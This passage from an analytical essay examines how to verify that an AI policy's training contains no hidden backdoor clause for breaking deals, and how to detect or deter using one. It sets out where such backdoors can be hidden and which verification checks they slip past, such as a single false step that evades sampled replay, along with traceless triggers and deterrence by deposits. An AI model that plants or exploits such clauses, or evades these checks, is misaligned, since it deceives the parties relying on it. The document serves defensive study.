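Verifiably training all the weights is even harder. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a proof system that needs about 15 minutes per training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier. They consider current techniques impractical for proving every step of a large language model's training.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove something that takes less computation to prove. The trainer fixes a model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation they measured took 41 to 59 seconds to prove. This proof is useful when the weights are secret, but it does not protect against an escape clause, because the counterpart already has the weights and can run the same tests, which a backdoored policy would pass.

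#### Replaying part of the run

In a sampled replay, the trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each one, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. The trainer must hand over all its checkpoints, or binding fingerprints of them, before it learns which intervals the verifier will pick.

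Choi and colleagues add a test that doesn't require any retraining. Models do unusually well on examples they have just seen. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, the test computes

$$\mathcal M(d,W)=(\text{average loss on unseen examples})-(\text{loss on }d).$$

This quantity is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on $d$. The test can expose invented checkpoints and missing data. If it uses 1% of the examples, the new checks together take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

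The test can't detect extra examples that the trainer never reported, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Replaying an interval reveals extra data only if the verifier picks an interval in which that data was used. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, because it may miss small additions to the data or small changes to the weights.

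Su and colleagues replay randomly chosen intervals of up to 2,000 steps and compare gradients instead of weights. In their test on the language model Qwen3, this added a computing overhead of 14.3%. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the tolerance. The counterpart still has to trust that a majority of the checking committee is honest and that the calibration was done honestly. The method also doesn't keep data private during a dispute or cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state.

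#### Recording every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step and occasionally replays one. At each update, the system records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch of data. It signs each record and links it to the one before, so the trainer can't alter an earlier record unnoticed. It then uses a random number computed from the new record to decide whether to replay that step, so the trainer can't know whether the step will be replayed until it has committed to the result.

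At every step, the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns and hashes the much smaller product, because saving all the weights would be too slow. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights that doesn't alter this product can't be confined to a few of them. During a replay, the system also compares a randomly chosen weight, and this comparison is more likely to expose a change that affects many weights.

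With 1% of the steps replayed, training a 2.02-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The verifier doesn't need to retrain anything and can check the record as it arrives, without storing all of it. But it needs the complete starting state, which a jointly generated seed would provide.

An honest trainer always passes, and a dishonest one is less likely to pass the more false updates it makes. If the system replays 1% of the steps, it will catch a trainer that made 300 false updates about 95% of the time, but one that made a single false update only 1% of the time. Liu and Sharma's experiments mainly concern secret changes to the training data and random damage to the weights. Such changes to the data usually affect many steps, so detection was nearly certain at the levels of harmful data that earlier studies had found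 effective. But a committer that controls the weights can replace the honest weights with backdoored ones in a single false step.

The protocol allows one attempt per run and counts an abandoned run as a rejection, just as in the coin flip. Liu and Sharma add that a cheat who could restart would need 100 full training runs on average before one went undetected. That estimate doesn't apply to a single false step, which goes undetected 99% of the time on the first attempt. Choi and colleagues look for unusually large jumps between checkpoints, which could expose a complete replacement of the network but probably not a shift as small as the one that plants the Fourier-feature backdoor.

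A deposit can make up for a low chance of detection. Suppose a cheating committer gets 12 if the replays miss its false step, and loses both the deal and a deposit $L$ if they catch it. If $p$ is the share of steps replayed, cheating doesn't pay when

$$12(1-p)-pL\le5,\quad\text{so}\quad L\ge\frac7p-12.$$

If the system replays 1% of the steps, the deposit has to be at least 688. A deposit of 100 is enough only if the system replays at least 6.25% of the steps.

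The record must also come from a program that the trainer can't manipulate, even though it runs on the trainer's own machine. The formal argument assumes that a cryptographic proof guarantees this. To save time, the actual system relies on obfuscating the program instead. Liu and Sharma call the program's resistance to tampering an engineering assumption. A committer that could extract the program's secret keys could sign a false record.

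Another option is trusted hardware, in which a protected area of a processor runs the agreed program and signs a statement that it did so. Xia and colleagues note that this is fast but requires trust in the manufacturer and in the design of the protected area.

| Method | What the counterpart learns | Reported cost | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | Every step followed the declared procedure | About 1,000 times the step itself, for LoRA | Cryptographic assumptions |
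| Choi and colleagues | The reported data broadly match the checkpoints | 1.3% of training, plus any replays | Tests without a formal guarantee |
| Su and colleagues | Sampled intervals match within a tolerance | 14.3% more computing | Honest calibration and an honest majority of checkers |
| Liu and Sharma | The run probably contains few false updates | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine |
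| Trusted hardware | The declared program ran | Low | The manufacturer and its design |

### A faithful run of a harmful recipe

At best, all these methods show that the committer followed the declared procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that verified training covers only the case in which the trainer contributes only computing power. A trainer who also supplies expertise helps design the procedure and can write the escape clause into it. Following the procedure faithfully will then install the clause and still produce a valid proof.

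The starting model is an obvious place to hide a backdoor. Developers often fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from random weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so a signature check in the original model will still be there even if the fine-tuning run is fully proven. Liu and Sharma's system requires the verifier to know the starting state, but that doesn't show how someone chose the weights. The parties should derive the starting weights from a joint seed, or use a public model that someone else released before the committer had any reason to tamper with it.

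The training data can also include examples that teach a policy to break deals whose prices end in certain digits. Kaneko proved that a clause taught only through labels can't have cryptographic protection, but it may still go unnoticed until the committer uses it. A proof of training would still pass, because the model did learn from exactly those examples. Hiding the data increases the risk, because the counterpart then can't look for them.

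The training code is a third place to hide a backdoor. Liu and Sharma let the trainer keep its update procedure secret as long as it stays the same throughout the run. In their formal argument, they limit the procedure's length so that most of the information in the model has to come from the data. But the verification key of a common signature scheme is only 256 bits, and the checking code is also short. A limit high enough to allow a realistic training program may leave room for code that writes a signature check into the weights.

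### Who supplies the expertise, and who may keep secrets

If the counterpart writes the training recipe and the committer only runs it, existing verification methods fit well. But the finished policy will act for the committer, which now has to worry that the counterpart has planted a backdoor. A counterpart that chooses the training data could teach the policy to accept bad prices in response to some harmless-looking phrase. The committer therefore has to examine the recipe as carefully as the counterpart would have examined one written by the committer.

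The parties can avoid much of this suspicion by using a recipe that neither of them wrote for the occasion, such as a published architecture, a widely used training program and a public dataset, with a seed chosen by coin flips. The resulting policy may perform worse than one an expert tailored to the task. In the running example, suppose tailoring would raise the value of an honoured deal to the counterpart from 5 to 6. If $q$ is the chance that the tailored recipe contains a clause that fires, the counterpart expects $6(1-q)-10q$ from it. Assuming the standard recipe is safe, the tailored one is better for the counterpart only if $q$ is below 1 in 16, or about 6%.

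A committer with valuable expertise may not want to reveal how it built its model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs can hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, because the proof or the method of checking it encodes that procedure. This is a drawback for a firm with trade secrets, but it lets the counterpart read the training code.

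Secret training data are less of an obstacle if the commitment is a simple rule. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer publishes fingerprints of its dataset and weights and proves that the weights resulted from training. Auditors can later request the results of calculations on the hidden material. A counterpart could ask how many training examples show someone breaking a deal after being paid. If the proven answer is zero, the data contain no direct example of the forbidden behaviour, though the proof does not show what else they contain.

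The committer could also use private data that it fixed before it had any reason to cheat. If it published a hash of the dataset two years before anyone proposed the deal, it probably didn't choose the examples with that deal in mind. The dataset could still contain a general-purpose backdoor, so this offers less assurance than letting the counterpart read the data.

In joint training, a fair seed ensures only that neither party starts with a secret key. Even with a harmless training recipe, the policy will still have ordinary flaws, and the party with more computing power or better knowledge of the data is likely to find more of them.

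Joint training also requires the counterpart to take part before the policy exists, and few committers could afford to retrain a large policy for each new counterpart. A committer could instead hold one public coin flip before training and invite everyone who might later deal with it to contribute a string. Each contributor would know that its own string had made the seed random. A counterpart that arrived later would have to trust that at least one contributor had been honest.

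## Whether using the clause exposes the committer to punishment

A counterpart that can't keep a clause out of the policy may still be able to punish its use. Even if no inspector can find the clause beforehand, using it leaves behind a broken deal and the input that triggered the breach, and either may reveal that the committer used the clause.

If the counterpart only wants to stop dealing with the committer, it has to notice the breach. To collect a deposit or warn other firms, it also has to trace the breach to a planted trigger and prove this with evidence that outsiders can check.

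### Noticing and recording a breach

If the rule is "deliver once payment has arrived", the counterpart will notice a breach when the goods don't come. But if the policy sets insurance payouts, a customer who receives $9,000 may never learn that it would otherwise have paid $10,000. A committer that wants to avoid exposure will prefer breaches that the counterpart may not notice.

To trace a breach, the counterpart needs the exact input, because rounding could destroy a signature. It also needs the contents of the policy's memory, since an accomplice may have delivered the trigger over several months. Both parties can record a hash of the input and memory before the policy acts. If the committer keeps the only full copy, the contract should treat a refusal to release it as a breach, because a guilty committer would otherwise delete it.

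### What a signature trigger leaves behind

A signature trigger leaves the clearest evidence. The logged input contains the deal's description and a signature, and the weights contain the verification key, so anyone can check whether the signature is valid. Goldwasser and colleagues don't discuss disputes, but their construction implies that a valid signature shows someone with the signing key approved an instruction to break this particular deal. The counterpart couldn't have forged it, so outsiders can accept it as proof of a clause even if they don't trust the counterpart's log.

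Even if the committer has hidden the verification key by obfuscating the network, the counterpart can change the logged signature one bit at a time and rerun the policy. Each change should make the signature invalid and restore the normal answer. With a 512-bit signature, if the policy breaks the deal on the logged input but keeps to it on all 512 variations, the counterpart has good reason for suspicion, though not proof. A committer can avoid this pattern by protecting the signature with an error-correcting code.

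The evidence is also weaker if the signature doesn't cover the rest of the input, as in the image version by Ngo and colleagues. Someone may then have copied the signature from another input, so a valid signature no longer shows that the key holder chose to break this deal.

### What an added key leaves behind

A counterpart that has the same input with and without the lattice-based trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key, then test the key on the first layer. The key's inner product with almost every first-layer vector should be close to a half-integer. The committer can make the distance from a half-integer as small as one millionth for a network with a million inputs, according to a lemma of Goldwasser and colleagues.

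An honest network would almost certainly fail this test. Suppose a network has a million inputs and 1,000 features, and the key has length 20 and 100 non-zero entries. By a rough count of the possible keys, the chance that an honest first layer fits any of them is below one in $10^{1000}$, even if the test allows gaps of up to 0.001. A vector that passes therefore shows that someone planted a backdoor, and anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

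However, the counterpart may not know the unaltered input. If the committer hid the key in the last digits of its own prices, only the committer knows what those digits would otherwise have been. An estimate of the key can be enough if its direction is within about one degree of the true one. The non-zero entries in this example have a typical size of 2, so the counterpart would have to guess each altered number to within about 0.035. The 1,000 inner products would then be closer to half-integers than chance would explain, by about four standard deviations.

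Since the same key works on every input, a second breach could be the work of anyone who extracted it from the first.

### Whether a trigger proves who trained the model

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that their backdoor vector $z$ could also serve as proof of who trained a model. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can check that the network gives nearly identical outputs on $z$ and on an input of all zeros. The trainer always passes, while someone who has only the network passes with negligible probability. Revealing $z$ lets others repeat the demonstration, so it works only once. The trainer could instead repeatedly give a zero-knowledge proof that it knows such a vector, without revealing $z$.

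The theorem concerns a trainer who volunteers $z$. By inference, a trigger would often not provide the same proof after a breach. In the earlier example of a paid deal that the policy declines, the committer invents a description of an unpaid deal, adds $z$ and submits the result. The counterpart sees only the submitted description and would also need the invented one to calculate $z$. If the lattice assumption holds, it can't feasibly find the invented description by searching.

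If the committer instead altered a genuine input that the counterpart also has, the counterpart can subtract the original from the altered version to get $z$. The counterpart can then multiply the first layer's weights by $z$ and check that the results are far closer to zero than outsiders know how to make them. This test also works for a policy with only a few possible actions, where identical final outputs would not be evidence of a backdoor.

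The result would show that $z$ came, directly or indirectly, from whoever drew the weights. It wouldn't show who submitted the trigger, because $z$ passes the test no matter who presents it. Honest first layers contain such vectors too, so the evidence of planting is that someone knows one, not that one exists.

The ownership proof also gives the committer an innocent explanation for having $z$. The committer can say that it planted the vector to protect its model from copying and never meant to use it on a deal. The parties can rule out this excuse by agreeing beforehand that the policy will contain no ownership mark of this kind.

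### The accident defence

A committer whose policy has broken a deal can blame an ordinary mistake. This defence fails if the input contains a valid signature, which would practically never occur by chance. It is much stronger for the Fourier-feature network, where the committer could use a natural adversarial example to break a deal and leave no trace of the key.

The defence is also strong for the collision backdoor if the counterpart can't recover $z$. The log then contains a paid deal that the policy wrongly treated as unpaid, and honest policies make such mistakes too. The timing may still be suspicious, because if a policy makes one mistake in 1,000 equally difficult deals, the chance that it falls on the most valuable deal is one in 1,000. But the largest deals are often unusual, which makes mistakes on them more likely.

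A training record can help separate mistakes from tampering. Choi and colleagues propose that trainers give an auditor their data, code and saved checkpoints. Their methods can miss a small planted change when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, but after a breach the auditor has a specific input to test. In their main experiment, the trainer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of an 18,000-step run. With a record like that, if the ninth checkpoint honours the logged deal and the tenth breaks it, the auditor can replay the 1,000 steps between them. If the replay also produces a network that breaks the deal, the declared training caused the change. If it doesn't, the committer may have altered the weights.

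This works only if the committer published hashes of the checkpoints before the breach, since otherwise it could invent a more innocent history afterwards. The comparison is also less useful for a clause in the random starting weights, because a replay would begin with those weights.

### Theft and framing

A committer can admit that a backdoor key existed but claim that someone stole it. Nobody can rule this out from the trigger alone. The claim is less plausible for a signature key, because observers can't learn it from past triggers, so a thief would have had to get it from someone who held it. Anyone who saw an earlier use of an added key and knew the original input could have stolen it.

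If the parties accepted theft of the key as an excuse, every guilty committer would use it. They can instead hold the committer responsible for any valid trigger, whoever submitted it. This poses no risk to a committer that drew its weights honestly, since it has no key to lose. A committer that bought its starting model does take a risk, because the supplier may have kept a key, but the committer could demand a similar guarantee from the supplier.

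A thief or former employee could also expose the clause. Someone who knew $z$ could adapt the zero-knowledge proof of ownership to convince the counterpart that a clause exists without handing over the key.

The committer may also accuse the counterpart of staging the breach. The counterpart can't forge a signature, and it can't feasibly find a collision vector in weights that someone else drew honestly. It could find one if it had supplied the weights itself, which is another reason for both parties to contribute to the seed. Framing is easiest when anyone can find a natural adversarial example, because the counterpart could then put one in its own part of the input and blame the committer for the result.

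Suppose a broken deal costs the counterpart 10, as in the running example, and entitles it to the committer's deposit. Staging a breach gives the counterpart the deposit minus 10, while an honoured deal gives it 5. If staging a breach always succeeds, the counterpart gains more from it than from an honoured deal whenever the deposit is above 15. Any penalty above 15 should therefore go to a neutral party, although the counterpart then has less reason to report real breaches.

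### A committer that avoids getting caught

Choi and colleagues assume that a dishonest trainer will lie only if it expects to escape detection with high probability. They call such a trainer a "covert adversary", a term from Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell (2007). Cryptographers often assume instead that an attacker will cheat whatever the consequences. A protocol can deter a covert adversary without making cheating impossible, as long as it detects cheating often enough that the adversary would rather follow the rules.

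A committer might plant an undetectable clause but never use it, because the trigger would leave evidence. The counterpart would then be as safe as if there were no clause. But the committer chooses the construction, and can pick one that leaves an ambiguous log instead of a signature. Because the committer partly controls the chance of exposure, the counterpart should estimate that chance using the least traceable clause the policy could contain.

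### How much future business deters a breach

Suppose the committer and counterpart can make the same deal in every period. Breaking one deal gets the committer 12 instead of 5, a gain of 7. If the counterpart exposes the breach, the counterpart never enters again, and the committer loses 5 in every later period.

Let $\delta$ be the committer's discount factor, the value it places today on receiving 1 in the next period. It is lower if the committer is impatient or thinks that the relationship may end for other reasons. The future deals are worth

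$$5\delta+5\delta^2+5\delta^3+\cdots=\frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

If $p$ is the probability of exposure, the committer prefers to honour the deal when

$$7\le p\,\frac{5\delta}{1-\delta},\quad\text{so}\quad \delta\ge\frac{7}{7+5p}.$$

The discount factor has to be at least 7/12, or about 0.58, if exposure is certain, and at least 0.74 if the probability of exposure is one half. The condition is the same for a committer that plans to break every deal until the counterpart stops it.

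The table also gives the deposit that would be needed to deter a breach if there were only one deal.

| Chance of exposure | Smallest discount factor that deters | Deposit needed for a single deal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.58 | 7 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 70 |
| 1% | 0.993 | 700 |

If only chance can end the relationship, a discount factor of 0.58 corresponds to an average of 2.4 deals, and one of 0.993 to about 140. A clause that is hard to trace can therefore be safe to use even in a long relationship.

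Public proof seems to deter breaches more when the committer has many counterparts, but only if it can't breach all the deals at once. With ten counterparts, a committer proven to have breached one deal could lose 50 per period instead of 5, and a discount factor of only 0.12 would deter it if exposure were certain. But the committer could break all ten deals in the same period, before anyone had published a log. It would then gain 70 once and lose 50 in each later period, which brings the required discount factor back to 7/12.

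### Punishing honest committers

So far, only guilty committers have been exposed to punishment. But if the counterpart can't tell a planted trigger from an honest mistake, forgiving an unexplained breach would encourage the committer to choose an untraceable clause, while ending the relationship would eventually punish every honest committer whose policy sometimes fails.

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) studied a similar problem in cartels. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm cheated by producing too much, or only that demand was weak. In their model, the firms respond to a low enough price with a price war of fixed length and then cooperate again. The threat stops every firm from cheating, but price wars still break out when demand is weak.

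The same approach works in the running example. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, honest policies break 2% of deals by mistake, and the counterpart stays out for a fixed time after any broken deal. The relationship is then worth about 50 to an honest committer. The committer loses about 4.5 by missing one period, which is less than the 7 it gains from a breach. It loses about 8.5 by missing two, so a two-period suspension is enough to deter a breach.

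An honest committer will face such a suspension once every 50 deals on average. If the threat works, every suspension punishes an honest mistake, and the counterpart knows this. The counterpart also loses about 9 in missed deals each time, so it may be tempted to forgive. But if both sides expect the committer to break any deal made during a suspension, the counterpart has a reason not to forgive, because it would lose 10 by entering one.

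Better evidence would spare some honest committers from punishment. If using any possible clause left a valid signature, the counterpart could forgive any breach that lacked one. But as long as the policy might contain a less traceable clause, forgiving such breaches would let the committer cheat unpunished.

### One decisive use

Future business deters a breach only if it is worth more to the committer than the breach. With a discount factor of 0.9, future business is worth 45. If a larger deal comes along in which using the clause would gain the committer 100, it will use the clause even if exposure is certain. It may have honoured a hundred small deals before then, but an honest committer would have done the same, so the counterpart can infer little from that record about what the committer will do in a large deal.

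*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that the threat of punishment may fail to deter AI systems that compete to expand. As the stakes rise, one competitor may become able to wipe out the others, and it then expects fewer future dealings in which anyone could punish it. In the extreme case, future dealings have no value to it, so no discount factor or chance of exposure deters a breach.

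A related problem arises when both parties know which deal is the last. If it is the tenth, the committer would break it, so the counterpart will stay out. With no future business at stake, the committer would then break the ninth deal too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. The argument assumes that the committer cares only about its payoff and that both sides know this.

A comment on the essay suggests letting many small interactions decide important outcomes, instead of a few large ones. For example, if using the clause in a deal would gain the committer 70, the parties could divide the deal into ten instalments, so that using it in any one would gain only 7. If exposure were certain and future business were worth 45, the committer would lose more than it gained by breaking an instalment. However, the relationship has to continue after the last instalment, and some decisions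 can't be divided, such as whether to reveal the location of a hidden weapon.

### Deposits and outside penalties

A deposit can replace the missing future. Suppose there is only one deal, and the committer loses a deposit $L$ if the counterpart proves that it used a clause. Honouring the deal is at least as profitable as breaking it when

$$12-pL\le5,\quad\text{so}\quad L\ge\frac7p.$$

If the chance of proof is low, the deposit has to be very large, and an honest committer has to tie up that money too. If the money could otherwise earn 5% over the life of the deal, a deposit of 70 would cost the committer 3.5, leaving 1.5 of the 5 it expects to gain from the deal. A deposit of 700 would cost it 35, so it would rather not make the deal.

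Future business reduces the deposit needed. With a discount factor of 0.5, later deals are worth 5 to the committer. If the chance of exposure is one half, the risk of losing those deals adds 2.5 to the expected loss. The deposit must supply the remaining 4.5, so it has to be 9 instead of 14.

The parties can avoid the question of proof by making the deposit payable after any broken deal, whether the cause was a clause, a thief or a mistake. If the counterpart receives 10 from the deposit, it ends up with 0, the same as if it had stayed out, while the committer keeps only 2. The committer then prefers to honour the deal, and the counterpart gains nothing by staging a breach. For an honest committer whose policy breaks 2% of deals, this arrangement lowers the expected payoff per deal to 4.94, not counting the cost of tying up the money.

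This requires a neutral party that can tell when someone has broken the deal. A neutral party can check a promise such as "deliver once payment has arrived", which would protect the counterpart even if it had never seen the policy's weights. If the promise is to negotiate in good faith, the parties may disagree about whether there was a breach, and a valid trigger in the log could be the only clear evidence.

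Fines from a court or regulator work like a deposit, except that the authority must be able to collect them after the breach. The essay on multipolar AI scenarios describes a central power that punishes broken contracts, much as law enforcement does in human societies, but notes that a world with such a power would no longer be truly multipolar. The size of either penalty makes no difference if using the clause would let the committer take control of the deposit or overpower the authority.
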